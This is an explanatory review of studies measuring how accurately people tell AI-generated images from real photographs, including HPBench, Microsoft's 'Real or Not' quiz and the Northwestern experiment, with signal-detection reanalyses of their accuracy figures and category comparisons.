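# How well people tell AI-generated scenes, objects and art from real ones

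## The task, its measures and the HPBench study of 2023

AI image generators are programs that produce pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. Some of these pictures are hard to tell from photographs. To measure how hard, researchers show people a mix of real photographs and AI-generated images, one at a time, and ask whether each is real or AI-generated.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran HPBench, one of the best-known tests of how well people tell AI-generated images from real ones, in *Seeing is not always believing*. Their 50 participants labelled 61.3% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues reported in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that players of a later online quiz from Microsoft scored 62%. Interpreting these scores requires knowing which images the researchers chose, how many were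 real and who answered.

Most current generators are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model receives real images with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by the prompt. An older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains two networks against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. GANs can make realistic faces, but they work well only on narrow types of subject, whereas a diffusion model can attempt almost any scene that a prompt describes.

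Earlier research on fake images dealt mostly with GANs, and often with faces. Lu and colleagues list eight earlier collections of fake images. Four consist mainly of faces, and all four were made only with GANs.

### Accuracy, hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

Accuracy is the share of all images, real and AI-generated, that people label correctly. The misclassification rate is 100% minus accuracy. Comparing accuracy with 50% makes sense only when half of the images are AI-generated. In an even mix, a viewer who ignores the images scores 50% on average, whether by always giving the same answer or by flipping a coin. If 80 of 100 images are real, a viewer who always answers "real" scores 80%.

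Accuracy also hides which mistakes people make, so researchers need two further rates. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated images that people call AI-generated. The false alarm rate is the share of real images that people call AI-generated. In an even mix,

accuracy = (hit rate + 100% − false alarm rate) / 2.

When half the images in a test are AI-generated, a suspicious viewer who catches 90% of them but also mistakes 70% of the photographs for AI-generated images has an accuracy of 60%, the same as a trusting viewer who catches 30% and mistakes 10%.

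Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates a viewer's ability from the viewer's habit of favouring one answer. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some impression of artificiality, and that these impressions form one bell curve for photographs and another for AI-generated images. The viewer answers "AI" when the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

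d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot separate the two kinds of image at all. The suspicious viewer and the trusting viewer above both have a d′ of 0.76. What differs is the threshold, which has its own measure:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

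A positive c is a lean towards "real" and a negative c a lean towards "AI".

### How Lu and colleagues built HPBench

The AI-generated images came from Midjourney V5, a commercial generator. Lu and colleagues wrote prompts in eight categories and added phrases such as "very detailed", "photographic" and "8K" to make the results look more like photographs. Annotators then discarded images that a viewer could recognise as fake at first glance. The team filtered the images because people who want a convincing picture usually generate several and keep the best. The 151 images that remained were presumably harder to identify as fake than an unfiltered sample would have been.

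For comparison, the team collected 244 photographs by searching Google Images and the photography site 500px with the same prompts. All the images were photographic in style, so HPBench has no category for art. It also has no category for buildings.

Calling the 151 images "diffusion images" is an inference. Lu and colleagues list Midjourney's type as unknown in their table of generators, although their review of earlier work groups it with diffusion-based systems. According to Midjourney's *Seeds*, every image starts from random noise, which fits a diffusion model, but the page does not name one. V5 is now an old version. Its predecessor was the default until 30 March 2023 (Midjourney, *Legacy Features*), and the versions released since V5 include V6 in December 2023, V7 in April 2025 and V8.1 in April 2026 (Midjourney, *Version*).

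The 50 participants were 31 men and 19 women. Forty-two were in their twenties and eight were between 30 and 45. Each person judged 100 images, 50 real and 50 AI-generated, without a time limit, and took about 18 seconds per image. A member of the project team sat with them. Nobody told the participants how many of the images were AI-generated, as Lu and colleagues explain in their appendix. Anyone who answered "AI" also had to give a reason.

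### Overall results

Participants caught 55.8% of the AI-generated images and accepted 66.9% of the photographs as real. The hit rate is therefore 55.8% and the false alarm rate 33.1%, which gives

d′ = z(0.558) − z(0.331) = 0.146 − (−0.437) ≈ 0.58

c = −½ × (0.146 − 0.437) ≈ 0.15

A d′ of 0.58 is low but well above zero. If the same people saw one photograph and one AI-generated image side by side, in theory they would pick out the AI-generated one about 66% of the time. The value of c shows a slight bias towards answering "real". This bias barely lowered their accuracy, since a viewer with the same d′ and no bias would score 61.4%.

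Participants in HPBench misclassified 38.7% of all the images and took 44.2% of the AI-generated ones for real. The published rates imply that about 1,933 of the 5,000 answers were wrong, of which about 1,106 accepted an AI-generated image as real and about 827 rejected a real photograph. Lu and colleagues write that the generator can deceive the human eye "to a significant degree (38.7%)", but that figure includes the errors about real photographs.

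The even mix of AI-generated images and photographs also affects how often an "AI" answer is right. HPBench participants were right 62.8% of the time when they answered "AI". If only one image in ten were AI-generated, and their hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, their overall accuracy would rise slightly, to about 66%, but only about 16% of their "AI" answers would be right.

Individual scores ran from 40% to 73%. The top score is weak evidence of special skill. If all 50 people had the same ability, their scores on 100 questions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best score would be about 72% on average. The lowest score is harder to put down to luck, since it is more than four standard deviations below the average.

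The 27 participants who had played with AI tools scored 2.7 points higher than the other 23, a gap that chance alone could plausibly produce in groups this small. Lu and colleagues report a gain of 3.7 points on AI-generated images and 0.7 on photographs. These gains average 2.2 points, but in an even mix of images they should average to the overall gain of 2.7. Men and women both averaged about 61%.

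In a second round of the experiment, Lu and colleagues collected 1,085 questionnaires through crowdsourcing. The set-up was the same except that participants did not have to justify their answers. Accuracy was much lower, at 49.9%, and the team concluded that people in a fast, noisy environment are completely unable to recognise high-quality AI-generated images. That may be true, but crowd workers who clicked through without looking would also score about 50%, so the average doesn't show whether participants were unable to tell the images apart or weren't paying attention. Either way, the 61.3% accuracy applies to people who took their time under supervision.

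### Differences between categories

Accuracy was highest for pictures of several people and lowest for objects. In the table below, the image counts, accuracy, hit rates and the label "Record" come from Lu and colleagues. The false alarm rates and d′ are calculated from their figures.

| Category | AI-generated images | Photographs | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
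| Several people | 10 | 12 | 67.5% | 59.7% | 25% | 0.93 |
| Woman | 30 | 49 | 66.4% | 62.8% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Man | 17 | 44 | 64.3% | 57.3% | 29% | 0.75 |
| Record | 15 | 21 | 62.3% | 58.3% | 34% | 0.63 |
| Animal | 29 | 53 | 61.3% | 60.3% | 38% | 0.58 |
| Plant | 13 | 18 | 59.8% | 50.3% | 31% | 0.51 |
| Landscape | 27 | 26 | 56.5% | 57.1% | 44% | 0.33 |
| Object | 10 | 21 | 50.8% | 38.0% | 36% | 0.04 |

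Participants scored highest on the three categories of images showing people. Lu and colleagues suggest that humans are especially sensitive to images of humans, and that the generator was still poor at drawing them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because greater sensitivity in viewers and more obvious flaws in the images would both raise the score.

Landscapes and objects were hard for different reasons. Participants caught 57% of AI-generated landscapes, about the same as for AI-generated men, but they also mistook 44% of real landscapes for AI-generated ones, the highest false alarm rate of any category. Striking landscape photographs may look artificial. With objects, participants mostly answered "real". They called 38% of the AI-generated objects and 36% of the real ones AI-generated, so they barely distinguished the two.

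The result for objects rests on only 10 AI-generated images. The published rates are consistent with each participant seeing six of the ten, which would mean about 30 people judged each image. That is enough to estimate fairly well how often people catch a particular image, but ten images are too few to represent objects in general. Replacing two typical images from the ten with two that 90% of people catch would raise accuracy for objects to about 56%, level with landscapes. The category with the highest accuracy, images of several people, also had only 10 AI-generated images. The gap of 16.7 points between the best and worst categories therefore rests on two very small sets, and the ranking needs support from later comparisons of scenes with faces.

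### The cues people named

Participants who answered "AI" could choose one or more of eight listed reasons or write their own. Lu and colleagues counted the listed reasons that people gave when they were right.

| Cue | What the participant noticed | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Missing or wrong fine detail, as in hair or creases in clothing | 332 | 28% |
| Smoothness | Surfaces too even, especially skin | 205 | 17% |
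| Intuition | No reason the person could describe | 169 | 14% |
| Blur | Blurred or unclear edges | 142 | 12% |
| Colour | Colours too bright, too dark or cartoon-like | 122 | 10% |
| Shadow and light | Lighting that breaks the laws of physics | 95 | 8% |
| Daub | Rough or uneven patches of colour or texture | 59 | 5% |
| Rationality | Illogical or contradictory content | 57 | 5% |

Texture and fine detail dominate, and contradictions in the scene's content are rare. Curation would produce roughly this pattern, because annotators had already removed the images with glaring faults. The team lists some definite flaws that got through, including fingers that overlap or have impossible shapes and signs with incorrect lettering.

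The counts do not show which cues are reliable, because the table omits the reasons people gave when they mistook a real photograph for an AI-generated one. If people called real portraits "too smooth" just as often as generated ones, that cue would not help tell them apart, even if it accompanied many correct answers.

### Fake2M and the automatic detectors

The same paper introduced Fake2M, a collection of just over two million AI-generated images that Lu and colleagues built to train detectors, programs that classify an image as real or AI-generated. HPBench participants did not see this collection. One million images came from a version of Stable Diffusion, another million from a diffusion model named IF, and 87,000 from StyleGAN3, a GAN. The diffusion models generated their images from the captions of existing web images.

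To compare detectors, the team assembled a separate benchmark, MPBench, with 11 sets of AI-generated images and three sets of real ones. The detector with the best overall average, a ConvNext network, correctly labelled about 99% of the real images and 79% of the AI-generated ones. The team then gave this detector an HPBench-style test with 50 real and 50 AI-generated images. Its error rate was 13%, compared with 38.7% for people.

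That result is hard to reconcile with another in the paper. The same detector recognised as AI-generated only 35.0% of the images in one MPBench set, which consists of about 5,500 Midjourney images that the team gathered from the generator's user community. At that rate it would miss about 32 of 50 Midjourney images, and its error on an even mix of real and Midjourney images would be about 33%. To make only 13 errors in 100, it must have caught at least 37 of the 50. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and a difference in version doesn't explain it, because the project page, InfImagine's *Sentry-Image* (2023), labels the MPBench set as Midjourney V5 as well.

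Lu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Style may be one reason, since the HPBench images all imitate photographs, as do many of the detector's training images, while a community collection may include illustrations and fantasy scenes. Differences in file size or compression between the HPBench photographs and the Midjourney images could also have helped the detector. Because the 13% error rate comes from one small, curated set, the 35.0% is a better guide to the detector's performance on Midjourney images in general. The detector had not trained on any Midjourney images because the lack of a programming interface kept the team from producing a training set.

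The trade-off between hits and false alarms applies to detectors as well as people. Another detector in the comparison, based on the image model CLIP, caught 79.8% of the Midjourney images after the same training but correctly classified only 75.4% of real images.

Newer work gives further reason not to treat 13% as a current figure. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real world Evaluation*, Li (2025) tested 17 detectors on material that included images shared several times on social media, and found that the detectors had clear limits under such conditions. In *OPENFAKE*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) argue that existing detection benchmarks rely on outdated generators or cover too narrow a range of images.

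## Two large online tests in 2024: Microsoft's quiz and the Northwestern experiment

HPBench tested 50 people under supervision on pictures from one generator. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft and Northwestern University gave the same task to tens of thousands of people on public websites, using images from several generators. Accuracy was about 75% in the Northwestern experiment and 62% in Microsoft's quiz, even though the Northwestern team had selected AI-generated images that looked convincing.

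### The "Real or Not" quiz

Each game of "Real or Not" showed 15 images picked at random from a pool of more than 1,000. The pool held 350 copyright-free real images and about 700 images from five diffusion models: DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion XL, Amazon's Titan v1 and Midjourney V6. Microsoft's team also added some GAN faces.

Roca and colleagues published their analysis in July 2025, using games played from 1 to 8 August 2024. About 12,500 people finished at least one game that week, and together they made about 287,000 judgements, or roughly 270 per image. The players were volunteers. On 5 August Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, posted an AI-generated image and invited people to take the quiz, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft wants you to get better at AI detection*. His followers probably know more about AI than most people.

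One of the published totals must be wrong. Roca and colleagues report 17,340 completed games, which at 15 images each would give only about 260,000 judgements, not the published 287,000. The higher total is more likely to be right because it fits the other results. The paper reports about 110,000 errors, which is 38% of 287,000 but 42% of 260,000.

### What 62% means

Players correctly identified 121,735 of the 193,779 AI-generated images they saw, or 63%. Subtracting these numbers from the totals leaves about 93,000 judgements of real images, of which about 38,000 were wrong. Accuracy on real images was therefore about 59%, give or take a point, since the totals are rounded. The hit rate is 62.8% and the false alarm rate about 40.7%, which gives

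d′ = z(0.628) − z(0.407) = 0.327 − (−0.235) ≈ 0.56

This is almost the same as the 0.58 in HPBench. With an even mix of real and AI-generated images, the quiz players would have scored about 61%.

About two thirds of the quiz's images were AI-generated, so a player who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67% and beaten the average player. Roca and colleagues describe their players' chances of detecting AI-generated images as "only slightly higher than flipping a coin". The players answered "AI" for about 56% of images. Someone who gave that answer equally often but at random would have scored 52%, so the players did have some ability. A player with the same d′ who knew the proportions would do best by answering "AI" about nine times in ten, scoring about 69%.

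A score from a single game is weak evidence of a player's ability. Even if every player had the same ability, scores on 15 images would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points. The reporter for Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip* scored 47%, and the GeekWire reporter's best score was 67%, a difference of three images.

Several news reports misread the 62%, which is the share of judgements that were correct. The headline of PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) presented it as a share of people. Roca and colleagues did not count how many people can recognise AI-generated images, and most players presumably got some right and others wrong. An early headline on PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't spot the difference* (2025) could be taken to mean that players were wrong 62% of the time, and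 the site corrected it a day later.

A separate Microsoft study adds to the confusion because it found a 62% error rate. In Microsoft's *Global Online Safety Survey* (2025), 14,800 people in 15 countries judged nine images in July and August 2024 and got only 38% right. The images came from the "Real or Not" quiz, according to Microsoft's *Safer Internet Day 2025* (2025). Gallagher (2025), in *AI or Not?*, then gave 38% as the result for the whole quiz.

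The survey's images were much harder than the quiz's pool. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 63% per image and exceeded 50% on only two of the nine. Careless clicking would have produced a score near 50%, so 38% suggests that most of the nine images misled people. Respondents were right about 35% of the time on the five AI-generated images and 42% on the four real ones. Average accuracy on images from the same pool can therefore be 62% or 38%, depending on which ones people see.

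### The images that fooled players

Players did best on pictures of people, with about 65% accuracy (Windows Central), and worst on natural and urban landscapes, with 59% to 61% (Neowin, *Barely better than "chance"*). This gap of four to six points is smaller than the one in HPBench. The people category presumably includes the GAN faces, which were hard to identify, so the gap may be wider for diffusion images alone.

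GAN faces and inpaintings were the only kinds of AI-generated image that players identified less than half the time. Players correctly called 45% of GAN faces AI-generated, only slightly more than the roughly 41% of real images they mislabelled as AI-generated. Roca and colleagues suggest that GAN faces look like amateur photographs because the GANs were trained on such photographs. They assume that the public has learned to recognise the polished, studio-like style of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney.

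Inpainting replaces one part of a real photograph with generated content. To make these images, the team used software to divide a photograph into regions and chose one object or area at random. A second model described it in words, and Stable Diffusion XL generated a replacement from that description. Most of the picture was still a real photograph, but the quiz counted "real" as a wrong answer.

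The hardest image was a real photograph of US troops in Afghanistan with a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because the shutter was so fast. Only 12.6% of players' answers were correct. Two other real photographs scored below 20%, and TechSpot noted that all three show the US military in unusual light and colours. The two hardest diffusion images, at 21% and 23%, were made with Amazon's Titan from a prompt and an existing image.

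Roca and colleagues warn against using the quiz to rank generators. They mixed easy images, which had visible flaws, with challenging ones, but the proportions differed between generators. A generator could therefore look more convincing because the team had picked fewer of its flawed images. The selection also affects the 62% figure, because the team tried to show the average output people are likely to see but did not sample each generator's images at random.

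Microsoft's detector, still in development, was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI-generated images, and its accuracy was consistent across types of content. Roca and colleagues do not say which images it was trained on or how well it handles cropped or compressed images. Without those details, it is hard to judge from the 95% figure how the detector would perform on images from a generator it wasn't trained on.

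### The Northwestern experiment

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested only images of people. They collected 149 real photographs, checked where each came from, and wrote prompts to produce similar scenes in Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance.

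Visitors to the experiment's website judged as many images as they liked and saw the correct answer after each one. Across all phases, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgements. The main results come from the 37,568 who took part between February and June 2024. They correctly identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.35, more than twice the value in the quiz.

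These figures exclude the 68 AI-generated images and four real ones that people judged correctly more than 90% of the time, because the team wanted to study ambiguous cases. If accuracy on those 68 images averaged 94%, including them would raise accuracy on AI-generated images to about 79%.

*When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good* (2025), an article in the business school's Kellogg Insight, states that people could tell real from fake in about five out of six images. That figure does not match 76% and 74%, and probably comes from a separate finding that 17% of the AI-generated images passed as real about as often as guessing would predict. The other 83% is about five in six, but it is a share of images, not of correct answers.

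#### Scene complexity

Kamali and colleagues sorted the images into four types, from simple portraits to candid groups. The averages only partly support their conclusion that people are more accurate on more complex images.

| Type of scene | Accuracy on AI-generated images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
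| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Portraits were the hardest to judge, but AI-generated candid groups, the most complex type, were almost as hard. The strongest evidence that complexity matters comes from the most deceptive images, the tenth that people judged least accurately. About 16% of portraits were in that tenth, compared with 3% of AI-generated posed groups. Portraits often have a blurred background and a standard pose, which leave fewer places for visible mistakes.

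Removing the easiest images may have hidden part of the effect. The team had trouble generating scenes other than portraits without obvious flaws, so many of the 68 discarded images may have been complex scenes. The choice of generator also complicates the comparison, because three quarters of the Stable Diffusion images were portraits and the team had built procedures to repair faces and hands in that generator's output.

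#### Viewing time

After a participant's first five images, the website chose at random how long to show each later image. With one second, people correctly identified 72% of both real and AI-generated images. With five seconds, both figures rose to 77%. Accuracy on real images then levelled off, while accuracy on AI-generated images rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at 20 seconds.

Longer viewing greatly improved accuracy on some images. Accuracy on one AI-generated picture rose from 27% at one second to 70% at 20 seconds. The website assigned viewing times at random, so the extra time must have caused the average improvement. Looking longer at a photograph may reveal nothing decisive, because real images rarely contain proof that they are real.

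#### Curation

To measure the effect of choosing the best images, the team reran the prompts for 39 of its AI-generated pictures at least 11 times each and showed participants all 482 new images. The curated originals were harder to identify than 84% of the uncurated images from the same prompts. In 35 of the 39 cases, accuracy on the curated image was below the average for its uncurated counterparts.

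The effect was largest for the most deceptive pictures. Where accuracy on the curated image was between 30% and 50%, accuracy on the new versions averaged 31 percentage points higher. Where it was above 80%, the difference was only 4 points. Part of this contrast is statistical, because an image that fools most people is exceptional and another attempt with the same prompt will usually be less convincing, whoever chose the original.

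If a curated image was hard to identify, new versions made from the same prompt tended to be hard too. The correlation between accuracy on the curated image and average accuracy on the new versions was 0.53. A prompt for a portrait of an American woman professor reliably produced convincing pictures, while one for a family photograph of a Persian woman in astronaut clothes with her husband and two toddlers usually produced pictures that were easy to recognise as AI-generated.

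#### A taxonomy of visible flaws

Kamali and colleagues grouped the flaws into five categories set out earlier in a longer guide, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024). They looked for these flaws in the 218 images that people judged correctly less than 80% of the time. They also used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to sort 34,675 comments in which participants explained why they thought an image was AI-generated.

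| Category | Examples | Share of the 218 images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra or merged fingers, teeth that overlap the lips | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, a look like a film still | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a strap that merges into a jacket, garbled text | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions, wrong reflections | 9% | 15% |
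| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral, wrong details on a uniform | 6% | 4% |

Functional flaws were the most common in these harder images, yet participants mentioned them much less often than anatomical ones. The two columns cover different sets of images, because participants could also comment on easy images and real photographs. Other results also suggest that functional flaws are easy to miss. Participants' accuracy was between 40% and 60% on a third of the images with functional flaws, compared with just over a fifth of the images with anatomical or stylistic flaws. Accuracy on images with functional flaws also improved most with longer viewing.

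A later experiment tested whether people can learn to use these categories. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson based on the guide. Each analyst judged 40 images from the Northwestern collection before the lesson and 40 different ones after it. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the comparison did not depend on one set being easier. Overall accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for AI-generated ones. Accuracy on real images rose 14 points, but with so few people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 points.

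### Why accuracy was 75% in one test and 62% in the other

The Northwestern participants did better than the Microsoft quiz players on both kinds of image, by about 13 percentage points on AI-generated images and 15 on real ones. The quiz included GAN faces and inpaintings, which the Northwestern experiment did not. These lowered the quiz players' score on AI-generated images, but they can explain only part of that gap, and they do not explain why the players judged so many real photographs to be AI-generated.

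The choice of real photographs may matter more. The quiz's pool included archive pictures with strange light and colours, and players called 41% of its real images AI-generated, compared with 26% in the Northwestern experiment. Neither team measured how artificial its real photographs looked, so this explanation is a guess. The subject of the images explains only a little of the difference, since quiz players scored about 65% even on pictures of people.

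Viewing time is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher Northwestern score, because participants reached 72% after one second. Curation can't explain the score either, because choosing convincing images and then removing the easiest ones should both have made the test harder.

Feedback probably helped the Northwestern participants, who called 63% of images fake at the start but became less biased after only a few answers. However, the intelligence analysts scored 72% on images from the same collection before their training, and the description of their test mentions no feedback. Analysts are not typical viewers, but their score suggests that the Northwestern images were also easier to judge than the quiz's.

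The Northwestern team also excluded anyone who failed to recognise one obviously AI-generated image. This check removes careless participants, but carelessness alone could hardly explain the gap, because about half of all quiz answers would have to be random clicks to bring accuracy down from 75% to 62%.

Results from other tests can vary widely even when the subject is the same. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult examples, mostly simple portraits, and found that 165 people were 54% accurate. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports about 85% accuracy for people judging portraits from newer generators.

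## Landscapes, buildings, objects and art compared with faces, 2024 to 2026

In HPBench and in Microsoft's quiz, participants judged pictures of people more accurately than landscapes. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse. Its 1,276 participants scored 46.6% on images with human faces, 49.9% on food, 51.7% on animals and 54.7% on landscapes. Later studies of scenes, buildings and objects suggest that a picture's subject affects accuracy less than the generator used and the researchers' choice of images.

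Cooke and colleagues designed their online surveys to resemble a social media feed, with images, audio and video clips. Participants could hardly tell AI-generated content from authentic content. Across all media, they recognised 38.8% of the items with AI-generated content and mistook 35.4% of the authentic ones for AI-generated, which gives a d′ of about 0.09. They answered "real" more than 60% of the time, and this bias lowers accuracy in any category with a larger share of AI-generated images. Even after the regression adjusted for this, the odds of a correct answer were about 24% lower for faces.

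The faces and landscapes may also have come from different generators. The Communications of the ACM version of *As Good as a Coin Toss* does not name the generators in its main text, but the team reports that the gap between faces and landscapes remained when it controlled for "model type". Different generators are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the team's test treated more than 12,000 answers as independent, even though many were about the same images.

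### Landscapes, architecture and interiors in April 2025

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, tested only images without people. In April 2025, 104 German-speaking adults judged 50 images of landscapes, architecture and interiors, without a time limit. Half were photographs from the free image sites Unsplash and Pixabay. For the other half, the team used five openly available generators and selected five images from the larger number each produced. Some prompts ended in an invented camera file name to make the results look more like photographs.

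Overall accuracy was 63.7%, which the abstract mistakenly presents as accuracy on AI-generated images alone. The average participant correctly identified 17 of the 25 AI-generated images (68%) and 14.8 of the 25 photographs (59%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.70, slightly higher than in HPBench or Microsoft's quiz, and show that participants answered "AI" slightly more often than "real". Högemann and colleagues do not report separate results for landscapes, architecture and interiors.

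Participants recognised 86.7% of the Kolors images as AI-generated but only 29.0% of the FLUX.1-dev images. The average for the other three generators must have been about 75%. Participants also called 41% of the real photographs AI-generated, so the FLUX.1-dev images looked more real to them than the photographs did.

Participants who felt surer were right more often with four of the generators, but wrong more often with FLUX.1-dev. In the most confident answers about FLUX.1-dev images, accuracy was almost 80 percentage points below the stated confidence. These images also drew only 35 of the 511 comments on AI-generated pictures. Several of the 35 described something too clean or too perfect, while comments on the other generators more often named a definite error, such as shadows at mismatched angles.

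Five images are a small sample of any generator's work, and Högemann and colleagues accept that chance may have affected the result. But in their statistical model, which allowed for differences between individual images, FLUX.1-dev's images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than those from three of the other four generators.

### Why 5,200 answers carry the information of about 197

The 104 participants gave 5,200 answers, but they tended to be right or wrong about the same images. Högemann and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation. For images, it is the correlation between two people's results, right or wrong, on the same image. It would be 0 if one person's result didn't help predict another's, and 1 if every image was one that everyone got right or everyone got wrong.

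The correlation was 0.243 for images and only 0.007 for participants, so it mattered far more which picture people saw than who was looking. The next step is the design effect, the factor by which this agreement reduces the amount of independent information. Each image had 104 judgements and each participant made 50, which gives

design effect ≈ 1 + (104 − 1) × 0.243 + (50 − 1) × 0.007 ≈ 26.4

Högemann and colleagues report 26.34, presumably from unrounded correlations. Dividing the answers by this factor gives the effective sample size:

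5,200 / 26.34 ≈ 197

The 5,200 answers are equivalent to about 197 independent ones, or about four per image. Recruiting more people would barely help, because answers about the same image have a correlation of 0.243, which limits each image to the equivalent of about 4.1 (1 / 0.243) independent answers. The margin of error around 63.7% is therefore nearly 7 percentage points, rather than the 1.3 or so it would be if all 5,200 answers were independent. These limits apply to conclusions about images in general. The 5,200 answers are still a large sample for estimating the average difficulty of these 50 images.

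If images in other tests vary as much in difficulty, many published gaps between categories are weak evidence. Ten images would give about as much information as 40 independent answers, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Two of HPBench's categories had only ten AI-generated images each. Cooke and colleagues would have needed roughly 70 images in each category to show that their eight-point gap between faces and landscapes was more than chance. Microsoft's quiz had a pool of more than 1,000 images, so its comparisons are more reliable, but detecting a five-point gap would still take about 180 images per category.

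In *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, an eye-tracking study from Toruń, Poland, Osińska, Kortas and colleagues (2025) showed 36 people 24 pictures for ten seconds each. The pictures covered six categories, with two AI-generated and two real pictures in each. Overall accuracy was 70%.

| Category | Accuracy on AI-generated pictures | Accuracy on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 53% | 92% |
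| Landscapes | 81% | 61% |
| Cars | 63% | 78% |
| Pets | 81% | 56% |
| Faces | 50% | 68% |
| Art | 58% | 61% |

Faces and art appear to be the hardest to judge, with about 59% accuracy each. But with four pictures per category, the margin of error is about 25 points. Accuracy averaged 50% on the two AI-generated faces and was 22% on one of them, so it must have been about 78% on the other. If the team had used only one of the two, faces could have been among the easiest or the hardest AI-generated pictures. One of the figures for faces must also be wrong, since the published total is 68%, but the average of 50% for AI-generated faces and 68% for real ones is 59%.

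The eye-tracking data did little to explain accuracy. Men spent 15% of their viewing time on the ears of the more deceptive AI-generated face, where generated hair and skin often merge badly, and women spent 7%, but men were not significantly better at recognising AI-generated pictures. Participants' gaze rested slightly longer on AI-generated pictures than on real ones, at 0.33 seconds at a time compared with 0.31. The evidence for this difference is weaker than reported, because the test statistic of 1.95 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the published 0.012.

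### Choosing between two images

Some researchers show a real and an AI-generated image side by side and ask which is AI-generated. People score higher on this task than on single images, even if their sensitivity is the same.

With a single image, if the viewer's threshold lies midway between the two bell curves, accuracy is Φ(d′ / 2), where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. With a pair, the viewer needs no threshold and can pick whichever image looks more artificial. The difference between the two impressions averages d′. Because both impressions vary, the standard deviation of the difference is √2, and accuracy is Φ(d′ / √2). For the d′ of 0.58 in HPBench,

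single images: Φ(0.58 / 2) = Φ(0.29) ≈ 61%

pairs: Φ(0.58 / √2) = Φ(0.41) ≈ 66%

In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, De Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025) used pairs of images to test how well people could tell real cars and buildings from ones generated by Midjourney 6.1. 255 engineering students at Delft University of Technology each saw 40 pairs, with up to five seconds per pair, and learned after each one whether they were right. Their accuracy was 73.3%, equivalent to about 67% if the images had been shown one at a time.

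The team also varied whether each image showed an ordinary or a futuristic design. The last column below shows values converted with the two formulas.

| Real image | AI-generated image | Accuracy on pairs | Equivalent on single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Futuristic | 91.3% | 83% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 75.8% | 69% |
| Futuristic | Futuristic | 70.6% | 65% |
| Futuristic | Ordinary | 55.4% | 54% |

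The students evidently treated a futuristic look as a sign of AI, which helped them when the AI-generated design was the futuristic one and hurt them when the real one was. The 36-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between categories in HPBench, even though all the subjects were cars and buildings. A researcher who happened to choose unusual buildings for the real photographs could therefore make architecture seem like a very hard category.

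Lee, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminability varies across themes of visual scenes in a 2AFC task*, reduced this problem by matching the content of each pair. They had AI models describe a real photograph in detail and generate an image from the description. Two hundred people judged pairs from 12 categories of scene, and their average d′ was about 0.70. Food had the highest d′, at 0.96, and indoor scenes the lowest, at 0.50. Images with humans were at about 0.81. If Lee and colleagues calculated d′ with the formula above, people chose correctly in about 75% of food pairs, 64% of indoor pairs and 72% of pairs with humans. Participants were less confident about food than about images with humans, even though they judged food more accurately.

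It is unclear from the abstract whether the 12 categories had 60 photographs in total or 60 each. If the total was 60, each category had only five pairs, and the ranking would be almost as fragile as the one from Toruń.

### Explanations for the difference between faces and scenes

Researchers have used people's skill with faces to explain opposite results. Microsoft's team attributed the higher score for faces to an innate ability to recognise them, according to PetaPixel. Cooke and colleagues suggest that this ability makes AI-generated faces more convincing. People perceive a face as a whole but recognise other objects by their separate parts, so they may overlook a small flaw in a face. Neither team tested its explanation. Lee and colleagues' results don't clearly favour either explanation, because images with humans fell between food and indoor scenes.

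Whether viewers know exactly how each part of a picture should look probably matters more than how many parts could go wrong. A sixth finger is plainly wrong, but a cushion or a branch can have almost any shape. The number of places where a picture can go wrong may also matter, as the Northwestern results for portraits suggested, but indoor scenes had the lowest d′ in Lee and colleagues' experiment even though they usually contain many objects.

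The results may conflict partly because Cooke and colleagues tested images of faces, whereas many pictures of people in other tests also show hands, bodies and clothing. People could find faces hard to judge but pictures of whole people fairly easy.

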